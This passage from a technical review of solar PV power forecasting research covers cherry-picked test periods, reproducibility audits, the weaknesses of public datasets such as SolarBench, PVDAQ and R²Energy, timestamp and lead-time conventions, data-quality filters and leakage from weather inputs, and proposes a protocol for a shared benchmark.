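Part of the gap between one-day and longer tests, though, comes from how RMSE is calculated. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 0.5 MW on nine days out of ten and 3 MW on the tenth. Ten papers that each test it on a different one of these days will report an average of 0.75 MW. One paper that tests it on all ten days will report 1.06 MW, because squaring gives the bad day more weight. The one-day errors are 29% lower on average, even though nobody selected favorable days. This effect is much too small to explain a fourfold gap, and it does not apply to MAE.

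Other innocent explanations are harder to rule out. The preprint compares one-day tests with the rest separately by horizon and by type of model, but not by season or site, so the one-day tests may come disproportionately from sunny places or summer months. Some authors may have meant their single day as an illustration. Journals could also produce the same pattern on their own by rejecting papers whose one test day went badly.

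For forecasts up to six hours ahead, skill scores were about 3 to 4 points lower for each extra year of testing, which is consistent with cherry-picking. For day-ahead forecasts, they were 6.6 points higher per extra year. The day-ahead result doesn't rule out cherry-picking, because persistence forecasts also do well on cloudless days, so an author who picks clear days will report a tiny error but a modest skill score. In the pooled data, the link between test length and skill was strongest below 180 days and negligible beyond a year, which supports the suspicion that the first study's 3.65 points had little to do with length.

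I think cherry-picking is likely in some papers, but it is unproven in general. Rerunning the one-day models on the same plants for a full year would settle the question, but that requires their data and code.

### Could anyone rerun the tests?

Dazhi Yang, then at Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research, examined this question directly. *A guideline to solar forecasting research practice* (2019) responds to worries about duplicated work, doubtful long-term value and results that nobody can reproduce, together known as the "solar forecasting bubble". Yang proposed five properties for future studies, with the acronym ROPES:

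- reproducible, so that others can obtain the same results
- operational, meaning relevant to how power grids are run
- probabilistic, physically based, or both
- ensemble, meaning that the forecast combines several models or model runs
- skill, meaning that the paper reports improvement over a reference forecast

Yang then checked 79 papers against the list. They were published between January 2017 and July 2018 in the six energy journals that had published the most solar forecasting papers. According to AIP's *ROPES* (2019), a news summary from the American Institute of Physics, four (5%) were reproducible and 15 were operational. The papers met the ensemble criterion most often, partly because ready-made machine-learning software had become widespread.

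Yang both wrote and applied the audit's criteria, so a second reader might classify some papers differently. The sample also covers solar forecasting in general, so the rate for PV output alone could differ. But Yang found only four reproducible papers, and even a lenient second reader would have to find many more to change the conclusion.

Yang also advised researchers to avoid simple hybrid models that do not advance the field, although hybrids did well in the 2021 preprint. The two views can be reconciled. If each team that builds a hybrid tests it on its own data against baselines it chose, hybrids will lead in the published record whether or not they are better. In another paper from the same year, which Meteorological Technology International quotes, Yang writes that "all papers claim superiority, which is clearly not possible".

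### Has practice improved?

Complaints about how solar forecasts are tested have hardly changed since 2019, when AIP Publishing (2019) reported that the solar community had no unified procedure for checking forecasts. In *Towards energy efficiency*, Mauladdawilah (2024) still named the lack of large benchmark datasets and standard performance measures as a significant challenge, especially for PV. Nguyen and Müsgens updated their meta-analysis with 5,823 values from 500 papers, and in *Forecasting Solar PV* they repeat their warning about cherry-picking and their request for a year of test data.

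Because published errors cannot be compared, recent reviews count how often each method is used. *Evaluating the impact of deep learning approaches* (Khouili, Hanine and colleagues, 2025) selected 26 of 155 papers and found that LSTM, a neural network that processes a series step by step, was the most frequently used algorithm, appearing in about a third of the selected papers. Such counts measure a method's popularity and give little evidence of its accuracy.

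Papers still label forecast horizons differently. *Advancements and Challenges in Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* (Di Leo, Ciocia and colleagues, 2025) uses "intra-day" for 1 to 24 hours ahead and "day-ahead" for 24 to 48 hours, while the two meta-analyses put the boundary at six hours. If the 10 MW farm receives a forecast at 13:00 for the whole of the next day, all of it is day-ahead in the meta-analyses, but under the 2025 definitions the morning is intra-day and the afternoon is day-ahead.

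Some papers from autumn 2026 follow better practices, although a handful of examples can't give a rate to compare with Yang's 5%. *Ensemble Complexity in Photovoltaic Forecasting* comes with public code, trained models and saved predictions, and its software records the choices made on validation data before it computes any test error. However, outsiders cannot fully reproduce one of its cases, which uses private data. *The Utility of Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Solar Power Production Forecasting* (Pavlík, Rohrhofer and Geiger, 2026) also has public code, but its data are available only on request, for non-commercial use, after a licence agreement with the website PVOutput.org.

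Test periods have improved less. *Foundation-Style Pretraining for Scalable and Transferable Distributed PV Forecasting* (2026) is otherwise carefully designed, keeping 139 of its 479 stations in Ningbo, China, out of training, in separate geographical clusters. But it tests only from 9 March to 24 June 2023, 108 days without an autumn or a winter. *A Retrospective Study of Multiscale Power Residuals and Clear-sky-index Persistence* (2026) tests from mid-July to mid-November, as its authors acknowledge. The two periods share no days of the year, so the papers' errors would not be comparable even if both had used the same plants.

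*Horizon-specific Expert Fusion for Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* (2026) is another paper that defines its own test on the GEFCom2014 data. It scores its models only on June 2014, a winter month in Australia. The paper acknowledges that its researchers had seen the public test periods while developing the method, and that their uncertainty estimates cannot replace a new blind test.

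## Which plants and measurements should the test data contain?

A test on one winter month in Australia, like the one in *Horizon-specific Expert Fusion for Photovoltaic Power Forecasting*, is weak evidence of how well a method would forecast output from a rooftop in Hong Kong or a large plant in California. A shared test should include plants that differ in ways that affect forecasting, documentation that lets other researchers use the data, and rules for handling hours when something other than the weather determined the output.

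### Climates, plant sizes and regional totals

The SolarBench results show that testing a model at only one site can be misleading. In forecasts 60 minutes ahead, SUNSET, a neural network that combines sky photographs with recent measurements, had an RMSE 16.8% lower than that of smart persistence in Paris but 10% higher in Nottingham.

Paris and Nottingham both have a temperate oceanic climate, so climate doesn't obviously explain the gap. The amount of data might, since the Paris record covers eight years and the Nottingham record one. Nie and colleagues found that an image-based model typically needed about six months of local data to match persistence and a year for stable results. Besides covering different climate classes, the test sites should therefore have records of similar length, or the organisers should publish each record's length next to the site's score.

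The records should also cover whole years. SolarBench's two Ghanaian sites have a tropical climate with a dry winter, but their data run only from April to September or early October 2022, so they miss most of the dry season. None of the 11 sites has a desert climate, and Nie and colleagues name the Middle East and South America as gaps.

*R²Energy* (Sheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 902 Chinese wind and solar stations, many more than SolarBench. Its 539 solar stations are in Anhui, Shanxi and Guangxi, which range from high and dry to humid subtropical. The benchmark labels heatwaves and rainstorms by the official Chinese warning thresholds, so researchers can score those hours separately. Rainstorm hours make up 0.4% of the Anhui solar record and 0.1% of the Guangxi record. Since neighbouring stations record the same storms, even hundreds of stations provide few independent examples.

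The test data should include plants of different sizes as well as different climates. Rooftop systems often have a fixed tilt and shade from chimneys and trees. Large plants may have trackers, which turn the panels to follow the sun and make the daily output curve steeper in the morning and flatter at midday. Large plants are also more likely to receive curtailment orders.

Regional totals are a separate forecasting problem because the errors of individual plants partly cancel. Take N equal plants whose forecast errors all have the standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two plants. The error of the total, as a share of total capacity, then has the standard deviation

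σ(total) = σ × √((1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N)

If each of 100 plants has a forecast error σ of 10% of capacity and the errors are independent, the error of the total is 1%. If the correlation ρ between plants' errors is 0.3, the total error is 5.5%, and adding thousands more plants would barely reduce it because it cannot fall below σ × √ρ. The correlation is higher when a weather front covers a whole province and lower across a wider region. Equally good forecasts can have a 5.5% error for a region and a 10% error for a single plant, so a benchmark should score the two separately.

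Regional totals need their own documentation. The solar fleet grows every month, and few operators meter every rooftop, so a "measured" total is often an estimate that the operator later revises. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) uses public regional series from PERFORM, a US government programme that released solar, wind and demand data for large American grid regions for 2017 and 2018.

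### What the documentation has to state

Forecasters need a plant's coordinates to calculate the position of the sun, and its tilt and orientation to calculate how much light reaches the panels. Pavlík and colleagues used the tilt and orientation of each of their 3,713 systems for this second calculation. The GEFCom2014 organisers withheld the locations, so *Horizon-specific Expert Fusion for Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* had to replace the sun's position with calendar features for those data.

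The test data should give both the AC capacity of each plant's inverters and the DC capacity of its panels. Suppose the 10 MW farm has 10 MW of inverters and 13 MW of panels, a common arrangement because panels rarely reach their rating. On a bright noon the panels could deliver 11 MW, but the inverters limit the output to 10 MW. A typical forecast error of 0.9 MW is 9% of the AC capacity but 6.9% of the DC capacity. Published studies differ in which capacity they use. *Horizon-specific Expert Fusion for Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* divides the AC output of a Californian plant by its DC rating of 893 kW, while *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) divides the output of seven Hungarian plants by their AC rating.

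A plant's capacity can also change. If a farm grows from 10 to 15 MW in July and the file lists only the final figure, an output of 8 MW at noon on a clear June day appears as 53% of capacity, which looks like cloud. Sheng and colleagues avoid this by dividing each hour's output by the station's rated capacity at that time. A dated list of changes would let users do the same and would also show when the owner replaced inverters or panels.

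### What the existing datasets contain

PVDAQ, a US government database of PV measurements, has the best documentation of plants. *Photovoltaic Data Acquisition (PVDAQ) Public Datasets* (Deline, Perry and colleagues, 2021) describes experimental and commercial systems, some with their own sensors for irradiance, temperature, wind and rain. Each of the large plants added later has a file that describes its location, hardware and every sensor channel, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2024).

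It was built to study how panels perform and age, so it has no archived weather forecasts, and researchers must find matching ones elsewhere. This can leave very few usable systems. *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) used only two small systems, of 2.4 kW and 6 kW, because no others had enough recent measurements that overlapped with its weather data.

SolarBench has the richest information about clouds, but it is mainly an irradiance benchmark. Only two sites have PV output: a 30 kW rooftop at Stanford, and a 3.275 MW research plant at Gatton, Australia, with data from late January to early May 2020. The published comparison of models covers eight other sites and forecasts only irradiance, which avoids many of the difficulties of a real plant, such as snow on the panels, inverter limits and breakdowns. In a separate experiment on the two PV systems, Nie and colleagues found that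 pre-training a model on irradiance from up to six other sites more than halved the local PV data it needed.

Two smaller sources have long or detailed records. *Improving Wind and Solar Power Prediction with Efficient Wrapper-based Feature Selection* (2026) uses the PVOD dataset, which covers ten plants in Hebei, China, and includes both forecast and measured weather. *NFISiS* (2025) uses data from the Desert Knowledge Australia Solar Centre (DKASC) in Alice Springs, where panels of many makes and ages have run side by side since 2008.

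| Dataset | Sites | Period | Resolution | Target | Weather data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEFCom2014 | 3 zones in Australia | 2012–2014 | 1 hour | PV output | Archived forecasts | Public |
| PVDAQ | US systems, from a few kW to 257 MW | Varies by system | Mostly 15 minutes | PV output | On-site sensors at some systems | Public, CC BY 4.0 licence |
| R²Energy | 539 solar stations in China | 2023–2024 | 1 hour | PV output | Reanalysis | No licence stated |
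| SolarBench | 11 on five continents | 2014–2024, 0.3 to 8 years per site | 1–2 minutes | Irradiance at 9 sites, PV output at 2 | Sky and satellite images, forecasts, reanalysis | Sample public, full release planned |
| PVOD | 10 plants in China | 2018–2019, 300 days | 15 minutes | PV output | Forecasts and on-site sensors | Public |
| DKASC | Arrays in Alice Springs, Australia | Since 2008 | 5 minutes | PV output | On-site sensors | Public |
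| Pavlík and colleagues | 3,713 systems in 33 European countries | 2020–2023 | 1 day | PV output | Archived forecasts | On request |

None of these datasets would be enough for the whole test, but researchers can combine them. *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories* (2026) assembled 440 rooftop sites from four public sources: 300 around Sydney, 100 in Britain, 30 from PVDAQ and 10 in Alice Springs. Adding weather forecasts with known issue times is harder, because only three entries in the table include them and also cover more than a few sites or more than one year.

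### The simulated "Solar-Energy" series

Machine-learning papers often test on a dataset called "Solar-Energy", which contains the simulated output of 137 hypothetical plants in Alabama every ten minutes during 2006. The data come from *Solar Power Data for Integration Studies*, a collection covering about 6,000 such plants. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, called NREL until recently) made the collection for engineers who study how a grid would cope with more solar power, and it warns against using the data for site-specific project work.

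The simulated data are easy to mistake for measurements. The names of the output files begin with "Actual", which NLR's own guide defines as "Real power output". A widely available copy is titled *Solar Dataset (10 Minutes Observations)* (2020), though its description does mention the simulation. In *Solar-Energy4*, a catalogue entry for the Alabama set, Lai, Chang and colleagues (2024) call the values "production records". *A Novel Distributed PV Power Forecasting Approach Based on Time-LLM* (2025) uses three Californian plants from the same collection and describes the data as "output power measurements".

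The Alabama set contains output from simulated plants, which don't break down, gather dust or receive curtailment orders. It is a poor test of ramps because NLR used a filter to smooth out fast changes in output. It covers only one year, so there is no second summer to test on. It also covers only one state, so the 137 series share much of their weather. The set contains no weather forecasts, although NLR's original collection has day-ahead forecasts of output.

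Including nighttime values makes forecast errors look smaller. In one Alabama file that *Time Series Dataset* examined, 47,252 of the 105,120 values are zero. A model that forecast those zeros correctly and had an average error of 10% of capacity on the remaining values would have an average error of 5.5% over the whole file.

Simulated data can be useful if it is clearly labelled. Vogt, Schreiber and Sick (2022), in *Synthetic Photovoltaic and Wind Power Forecasting Data*, calculated the output of 120 virtual German PV plants from measured weather and paired it with real weather forecasts for 500 days. Forecast errors on this data were comparable to those on real plants. Muller, Anderson and Deceglie (2023), in *Generating Synthetic Time Series Photovoltaic Data with Real-World Physical Challenges and Noise*, add known faults to synthetic series. Organisers could use such data to check whether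 their quality filters find the faults and keep the good data.

### Quality problems and the rules they need

A one-hour error in the time stamps can outweigh the differences between models. If a 10 MW farm peaks at 8 MW on a clear 12-hour day, a perfect forecast shifted by one hour misses by about 1.3 MW, or 13% of capacity, on average during daylight. *Improving Model Chain Approaches for Probabilistic Solar Energy Forecasting* (2024) corrected such a mismatch in data for the Jacumba plant in California. The hourly output, which was simulated, was stamped at the start of each hour and the other data at the end. An earlier study of the same plant had not corrected the mismatch.

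The organisers should publish times in UTC, which has no summer time, and state whether each timestamp marks the start or end of its interval. They can check the timestamps on clear days, when the output of a fixed, south-facing plant in the northern hemisphere should be roughly symmetrical around solar noon.

Under curtailment, a grid operator might order a solar farm down to 4 MW at a sunny noon when it could deliver 8 MW. A perfect weather-based forecast would then miss by 4 MW. A forecast that starts from the latest reading will also be wrong for the next few hours, because that reading no longer reflects the available sunlight. Deleting the curtailed hours would remove sunny hours from the test, since curtailment tends to happen when the sun is strong.

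The dataset needs a flag for every curtailed interval, in both the history and the test period. Where a plant's control system estimates the power the plant could have delivered, the organisers should also publish that estimate and score weather-based forecasts against it. The systems in *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting* are so small that no curtailment was expected, but that assumption isn't safe for a benchmark with large plants.

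Snow and outages can both reduce a solar farm's output to zero in daylight, but they need different treatment. Snowy days belong in the main score because a good model should be able to use weather forecasts to predict them. Breakdowns are rarely predictable, but planned maintenance is known in advance, so the organisers should give every participant the schedule. Partial outages are the hardest to find because a farm with half its inverters off can have similar output to one under cloud. Inverter logs or an on-site irradiance sensor can distinguish the two.

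**Stuck sensors and gaps.** A meter that repeats 4 MW from morning to evening has probably failed, and comparison with an irradiance sensor can confirm it. Linear interpolation fills a gap with a straight line, and scoring forecasts against that line rewards smooth ones, so a three-hour gap should stay empty. The effect is negligible for SolarBench's Ghanaian sites, because the instruments took one reading a second and the data's contributors interpolated only on days with fewer than 100 missing readings.

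### How filters make the test easier

The study of Hungarian plants removes every daytime value of zero, treating them as signs of malfunction or maintenance. The grid operator still had to replace the missing power in those hours. Suppose the 10 MW farm's forecasts have an RMSE of 1.0 MW over a month with 360 daylight hours. If the farm then fails for four hours while the forecast is 6 MW, the RMSE rises to about 1.18 MW. Deleting those four hours hides the increase, and the same filter would delete a day when snow covered the panels.

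SolarBench's Nottingham data include only minutes when the sun is at least 15° above the horizon, because the camera's view is limited. The sun never gets that high there from early December to early January. Another filter removes minutes when separately measured components of the sunlight disagree by 5% or more, which may well happen most under fast-moving broken cloud. The remaining data average about three hours a day, compared with nearly twelve in Hong Kong. Nottingham had the lowest persistence error of the SolarBench sites at 60 minutes, and the missing hours could be part of the reason.

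R²Energy has the strictest rule. Sheng and colleagues flag an hour if its value is missing, belongs to a run of identical values longer than 24 hours, or lies more than three standard deviations from the station's mean. They then discard every window that contains a flagged hour. A window covers both the history and the period to be forecast, and lasts 25, 48 or 144 hours depending on the task.

If 1% of hours are flagged at random, 78% of the 25-hour windows remain usable, compared with 62% of the 48-hour windows and 24% of the 144-hour windows. Real faults come in clusters, which reduces the loss. Ten scattered flags rule out up to 480 windows of 48 hours, while one ten-hour failure rules out 57.

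The rule also means that the three tasks are scored on different hours. R²Energy's physical baseline calculates output from the weather in the target hour and ignores the history, so its error would be the same in all three tasks if they were scored on the same hours. In Shanxi, however, its error fell from 17.6% of capacity with the shortest windows to 17.0% with the longest, and in Guangxi from 11.7% to 11.3%. In Anhui it barely changed. This suggests that longer windows leave slightly easier hours, though window length also affects how the hours near a gap count.

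Sheng and colleagues want to test how well models convert weather into power, not how well they clean data, so using only clean windows is defensible for their purpose. But a forecasting service can't skip the day after a meter failure. *Horizon-specific Expert Fusion for Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* is less strict, requiring valid values for the whole target period and the latest reading, but for only half of the previous 24 hours. A shared test could go further and exclude only the invalid target hours from scoring.

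Flagging readings more than three standard deviations from the mean works poorly for solar output. At a station with 12 hours of daylight, where half the days peak at 80% of capacity and half at 40%, the mean is 19% and the standard deviation is 25%, so the upper limit is 95% and the lower limit is below zero. The rule can't flag a zero at noon or 3 MW at midnight from a 10 MW farm.

At a very cloudy station, the rule flags valid data as errors. If output peaks at 25% on four days in five and at 80% on the fifth, the limit drops to 65%, and the rule flags every sunny noon. More than a third of the 48-hour windows would be removed, and the rest would contain no sunny day. A better test compares each value with the clear-sky power at that moment and flags output that is far above it or that occurs at night.

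The 24-hour rule for identical values has the same weakness. Solar output returns to zero every night, so the rule misses a meter that sticks only during the day. It also treats a plant covered by snow for two days as a broken sensor, because the plant's output stays at zero for more than 24 hours.

The test data should keep every hour and flag those with unreliable measurements, breakdowns or curtailment. The organisers can then publish two scores, one for all hours with a reliable measurement and one for the hours when the plant was fully available. The difference between them is the error that comes from breakdowns and curtailment.

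### Why plant data are scarce

Nie and colleagues attribute the shortage of PV output data to ownership, privacy and security. A household's output data, published with exact coordinates, identifies a home. A commercial plant's output lets competitors estimate its revenue and spot its breakdowns, and its owners gain little by publishing the data.

To overcome this, the U.S. Department of Energy offered plant owners grand prizes of $80,000 to $130,000 for good datasets, and up to $200,000 in bonuses for four winners who would add new data every year for six years. The winning datasets are now in PVDAQ and include data from a 257 MW plant in California and a 38.7 MW plant in Georgia.

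Data that system owners share online cost less but have more gaps. The 3,713 systems that Pavlík and colleagues took from PVOutput.org have an average of about 830 days of data, out of a possible 1,461. *It's TIME* (2026), a general time-series benchmark, took its solar data from the same website and uses only three Australian stations.

Organisers could make publication easier by rounding plant coordinates to 0.1°, which would hide less than GEFCom2014 did. A plant could then be anywhere in a cell about 11 km from north to south, but its calculated solar time would be off by at most 12 seconds. That is accurate enough for forecasts that rely on weather models, whose grid cells are often as large. It is too coarse for forecasts from sky cameras or satellites, because a few kilometres can change when a cloud arrives, so those tests need owners who agree to publish the exact location.

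## Which horizons should be tested, and what may a model know when it forecasts?

How far ahead a forecast reaches affects how precisely the organisers must locate each plant, which inputs are useful, when forecasts are due and how large the errors are. A protocol should therefore fix the lead times early, based mainly on the decisions people use the forecasts to make.

### Horizons that match decisions

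Grid operators who balance supply and demand, battery operators, and traders who correct earlier sales mostly need forecasts up to about six hours ahead. Nie and colleagues define solar nowcasting as forecasting from several minutes to six hours ahead and link it to similar decisions. SolarBench's tasks stop at two hours, so they omit the range between two and five hours where weather models become more accurate than satellite forecasts in the comparisons that Lorenz and colleagues collected.

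Market rules can narrow the choice further. To match the start of the real-time market window of CAISO, California's grid operator, Solar Forecast Arbiter's help page uses an issue time of 00:45 and a lead time of 75 minutes. A one-hour forecast in five-minute steps would then cover 02:00 to 03:00, which is 75 to 135 minutes after issue. A benchmark that scored forecasts made 60 minutes ahead would be testing forecasts that arrive too late for this market.

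The other main decision is how much power to sell the next day. Narynbaev writes in *Методика прогнозирования выработки СФЭС на сутки вперёд*, a Russian study of day-ahead solar forecasting, that most electricity trading takes place in the day-ahead market, in hourly blocks, and that a balancing market settles the deviations afterwards.

Six hours is also a convenient technical boundary between the two tasks. Narynbaev considers NWP the most reliable input for forecasts more than six hours ahead. Möhrlen and colleagues advise organisers that if nobody needs forecasts for less than six hours ahead, they may not need a live data feed, which is one of the most time-consuming parts of preparing a trial. They also suggest dropping lead times beyond the next day unless someone uses them.

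A shared test needs at least two tasks: frequently updated forecasts up to six hours ahead, and one forecast a day for the whole of the next day.

### "Day-ahead" has several meanings

Named horizon classes are a poor substitute for lead times because papers define them differently. A forecast 36 hours ahead is medium-term in the scheme of Sheng and colleagues, where that class covers 1 to 15 days, but short-term in *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting*, where that class covers hours to days. Di Leo and colleagues would call it day-ahead, and it would be long-term under one of the schemes that Nguyen and Müsgens found.

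Papers that describe their forecasts as "day-ahead" still set different tasks. The table shows how far ahead each task requires a model to predict noon output, usually the most valuable number in the forecast.

| Source | When the forecast is made | Lead time for noon |
|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Any hour, for the next 24 hours | 1 to 24 hours |
| Dehghan and colleagues | Before the target day begins | At least 12 hours |
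| *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting*, Colorado system | 23:00 the evening before | 13 hours |
| Solar Forecast Arbiter's example | 13:00 the day before | 23 hours |
| A market that closes at 10:00 | 10:00 the day before | 26 hours |

The protocol should therefore state the issue time, lead times, resolution and update frequency. Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Forecast Definitions* also includes the time zone, which the platform attaches to the site, and whether each value is the mean, minimum or maximum over its interval. The platform requires the length of each forecast to equal the time between forecasts, so that exactly one forecast covers each moment.

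A test protocol needs to define lead time, because computing and sending a forecast takes time. Möhrlen and colleagues measure it from delivery to the start of the first forecast interval. If a provider starts computing at 08:00 and delivers at 08:30 a forecast that begins at 09:00, the lead time is 30 minutes, although the newest data in the forecast are an hour old by 09:00. This rule suits a benchmark because the organiser can verify the delivery time. It also means that, for the same lead time, providers that compute more slowly must use older data, as in real use.

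A question on a statistics forum, *what does this statement about a forecasting lead time mean*, is an example of the confusion over lead times. It is about NLR's wind forecasts for Texas, which are described as having a lead time of 11 hours. The first row of the file has an issue time of 18:00 on 30 December and a forecast time of midnight at the start of 1 January, 30 hours later. Most of the discrepancy disappears if the times are in UTC. In winter, 18:00 UTC is noon in Texas and the local day starts at 06:00 UTC, so the first rows belong to the evening of 31 December. The forecast for the first hour of 1 January in Texas, issued at noon the day before, would then have a lead time of 12 hours. The remaining hour may come from the way the file labels its intervals.

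### Why interval labels can leak the answer

Suppose the file for the 10 MW farm stamps each hourly value with the start of its hour, but a researcher assumes the stamp marks the end. For a forecast made at noon, the researcher gives the model the value labelled 12:00 as the latest reading. That value is the average output from 12:00 to 13:00, so the model has been given the first hour it is supposed to predict, and its hour-ahead score will be misleadingly good.

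The data alone may not show which timestamp convention applies. Dehghan and colleagues found an apparent one-hour mismatch between the output of their plant in Southampton and the weather data. Moving the output back by one hour raised the R² (the share of variation explained) of a simple irradiance check from 0.42 to 0.60. But their learned models were slightly more accurate without the correction, probably because they could compensate for a constant offset. When the researchers repeated the check on training data only, two of the nine training sets pointed to a two-hour shift. *Horizon-specific Expert Fusion for Photovoltaic Power Forecasting*, the September 2026 study of a Californian plant from the PVDAQ database, simply states that it treats each timestamp as the start of its interval. Organisers can ask the plant operator which convention applies so that participants don't have to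 guess.

### A day-ahead forecast due at 10:00

Suppose that the 10 MW farm's clocks show UTC and that its owner must submit a forecast by 10:00 for every hour of the next day. The lead times then run from 14 hours, at the start of that day, to 38 hours, at its end.

The main input is a weather forecast. The Global Forecast System (GFS), the global model of the US weather agency NOAA, starts a new run at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC. Each run takes several hours to compute and distribute, assumed here to be six, as in the PVDAQ study.

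| Weather run | Available at | Usable at 10:00? | Age of the run at noon the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | 06:00 | Yes | 36 hours |
| 06:00 | 12:00 | No, still computing | 30 hours |
| 12:00 | 18:00 | No, not yet started | 24 hours |
| 18:00 | 00:00 the next day | No, not yet started | 18 hours |

The newest usable weather run is from midnight, so its forecasts for the next day have lead times of 24 to 48 hours, ten hours longer than those of the power forecast.

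A researcher who rebuilds the test years later will find all four of the previous day's weather forecast runs in the archive, including the last one, which the farm's owner could not have had when forecasting. Using that run would still count as forecasting from the day before, but it would cut the age of the weather information for noon from 36 hours to 18.

Some archives have a less visible version of this problem. Dehghan and colleagues used one in which every hourly value is the prediction made exactly 24 hours earlier. The value for noon tomorrow was therefore predicted at noon today, two hours after the 10:00 deadline, and every value for later than 10:00 tomorrow also misses the deadline. The researchers acknowledge that such a series combines successive updates and does not match any single forecast. The archive nearly suited their task, in which the forecast is due just before the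 target day begins, but one of their inputs looks an hour ahead, so the last hour of the day used a prediction made on the target day itself. For the 10:00 deadline, an archive with a constant lead of 48 hours would be safe, but some of its values would be up to a day older than necessary.

Daylight saving time can change which weather model run is available at a deadline set in local time. In California, 10:00 local time is 18:00 UTC in winter and 17:00 UTC in summer. If a run becomes available six hours after its nominal time, the 12:00 UTC run arrives exactly at the winter deadline but an hour after the summer one. Participants would then have weather information six hours fresher in winter, only because the clocks change. The organisers should publish the deadline in UTC for each season and name the newest run that participants may use.

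### Why lead times need separate scores

Forecast errors grow with lead time. On SolarBench, the median error across sites for ViT, a neural network that takes sky images as input, rose from 86 W/m² at 10 minutes to 133 W/m² at 120 minutes. A single average over these lead times would overstate the error at 10 minutes and understate it at 120 minutes.

The ranking of models can also change with the horizon. Nie and colleagues found that ViT was most often the best model, but SUNSET did better at several lead times in Paris and Hong Kong, and OmniVision, which adds satellite images, did better at longer lead times in Golden (Colorado) and Kologo (Ghana). In the PVDAQ study, a neural network called N-HiTS beat a fine-tuned Chronos-2 at horizons up to 30 minutes but did worse from 45 minutes on.

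An average across horizons also gives more weight to the range with more time steps. With 16 steps of 15 minutes, 12 are more than an hour ahead, so they make up three quarters of the average. Someone who needs forecasts for the next 30 minutes could easily pick the wrong model from such a score. For this reason, Möhrlen and colleagues recommend evaluating hour-ahead, day-ahead and week-ahead forecasts separately. Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Use Cases* describes an example with separate hour-ahead and day-ahead trials at the same sites.

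The organisers should publish day-ahead errors by hour of the day rather than by lead time. With one deadline a day, each lead time always belongs to the same hour, and in the example noon is always 26 hours ahead. A table of errors by lead time would mostly show that errors are large at midday and zero at night. In *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting*, the weather model's irradiance errors did not grow substantially on the second day, so the hour of the day may well matter more than the lead time within this range. To measure the effect of lead time itself, the organisers would need forecasts for the same hours from at least two issue times.

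### What had arrived by the issue time

A model may use only information that had reached the forecaster by the issue time. Applying this rule takes care because most datasets record when something happened, not when the forecaster received the data.

The hourly meter reading at the 10 MW farm for 11:00 to 12:00 is complete at noon. If readings take 30 minutes to arrive, the latest reading available to a forecast made at noon is the one for 10:00 to 11:00. Because the data are hourly, the half-hour delay makes the latest available reading a full hour older. Delays can be much longer. In HEFTCom2024, solar measurements reached the entrants about a day late.

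Delayed or missing readings increase forecast error most at short lead times. *A Retrospective Study of Multiscale Power Residuals and Clear-sky-index Persistence* replays forecasts up to four hours ahead with delayed or missing readings. When the researchers restored one model's last reading and updated its estimate of the plant's current level, the error fell most for the first 15 minutes of the forecast.

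Few public datasets include arrival times, so researchers have to assume them. In the PVDAQ study, the models may use meter readings up to the issue time. A separate step that corrects each model's recent errors has to wait another 60 minutes for the same measurements. Both assumptions are explicit, but they can't both be true of one data feed. A benchmark should use a single delay everywhere, preferably one the organisers have measured at the plants.

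The same question applies to satellite data. *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting* uses a historical satellite series that ends seven days before the present. This series is good for training a model and checking its output afterwards, but a live forecast could not use yesterday's values from it.

Testing with weather forecasts requires an archive of each run as the weather service issued it, with its start time and all its lead times. The PVDAQ study needed 33,252 GFS records for a single plant, and the researchers decoded all but 13. They kept the affected power data in the test and marked the weather as missing, just as a forecasting service would have to keep working when its feed fails. Runs start every six hours, and the researchers assume they take six hours to arrive, so the newest weather information in the study is always between 6 and 12 hours old. A power forecast four hours ahead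 can therefore rely on a weather prediction made up to 16 hours before the target time. The researchers acknowledge that the actual arrival times are unknown.

Even an archive of forecasts stored as issued is inconsistent over time, because weather services upgrade their models. The High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a US regional model with a 3 km grid, received a new version in December 2020 that predicts irradiance substantially better than the old one. A power model trained on forecasts from before the upgrade learns to correct errors that no longer occur. The organisers could rerun the newest weather model over old dates, but the test would then no longer use forecasts as issued. It is simpler to publish the upgrade dates and let participants deal with them, as they would have to in practice.

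### Reanalysis as a stand-in for the future

In R²Energy, Sheng and colleagues give their models the weather for the hours they forecast, but take it from ERA5-Land, a reanalysis with a 0.1° grid. They call this a "perfect prognosis" proxy for NWP.

There is a good case for testing models on reanalysis weather instead of weather forecasts if the aim is to compare how well they turn weather into power, because errors in the weather forecasts would add noise to the comparison. Every model receives the same inputs, so none has an advantage. A reanalysis also covers all 902 stations in one consistent format, and nobody has to reconstruct when each forecast run became available.

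The cost is that the errors are not those of real forecasts. R²Energy's results suggest how much this can matter at long lead times. For solar stations in Anhui, the mean absolute error of GRU, a recurrent neural network that did well throughout, was 8.4% of capacity when it predicted the next 24 hours and 8.6% when it predicted the next 72. In Shanxi the error fell slightly, from 10.2% to 10.0%. Forecasting three days ahead looks about as easy as forecasting one, since the reanalysis already contains the clouds of the third day. (The two tasks also use slightly different hours, which blurs the comparison.)

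The ranking might also change with less accurate weather input. Sheng and colleagues attribute GRU's strong results to the way it takes in the weather at each step, which stops its own errors from building up. A model that relies on its weather input in this way gains a lot when the input is close to the truth. It might lose some of that advantage when the input puts a cloud bank in the wrong place, but R²Energy can't test this.

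Sheng and colleagues call the protocol "leakage-free", which is fair in the sense that no model sees the output of the hours it has to predict. But every prediction uses information from after the issue time, which someone selling power would not have when making the forecast. The practice is common. Sangrody, Sarailoo and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Weather Forecasting Error in Solar Energy Forecasting* that researchers generally use observed weather in their models, while forecasts in practice depend on predicted weather.

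### How large is the gap?

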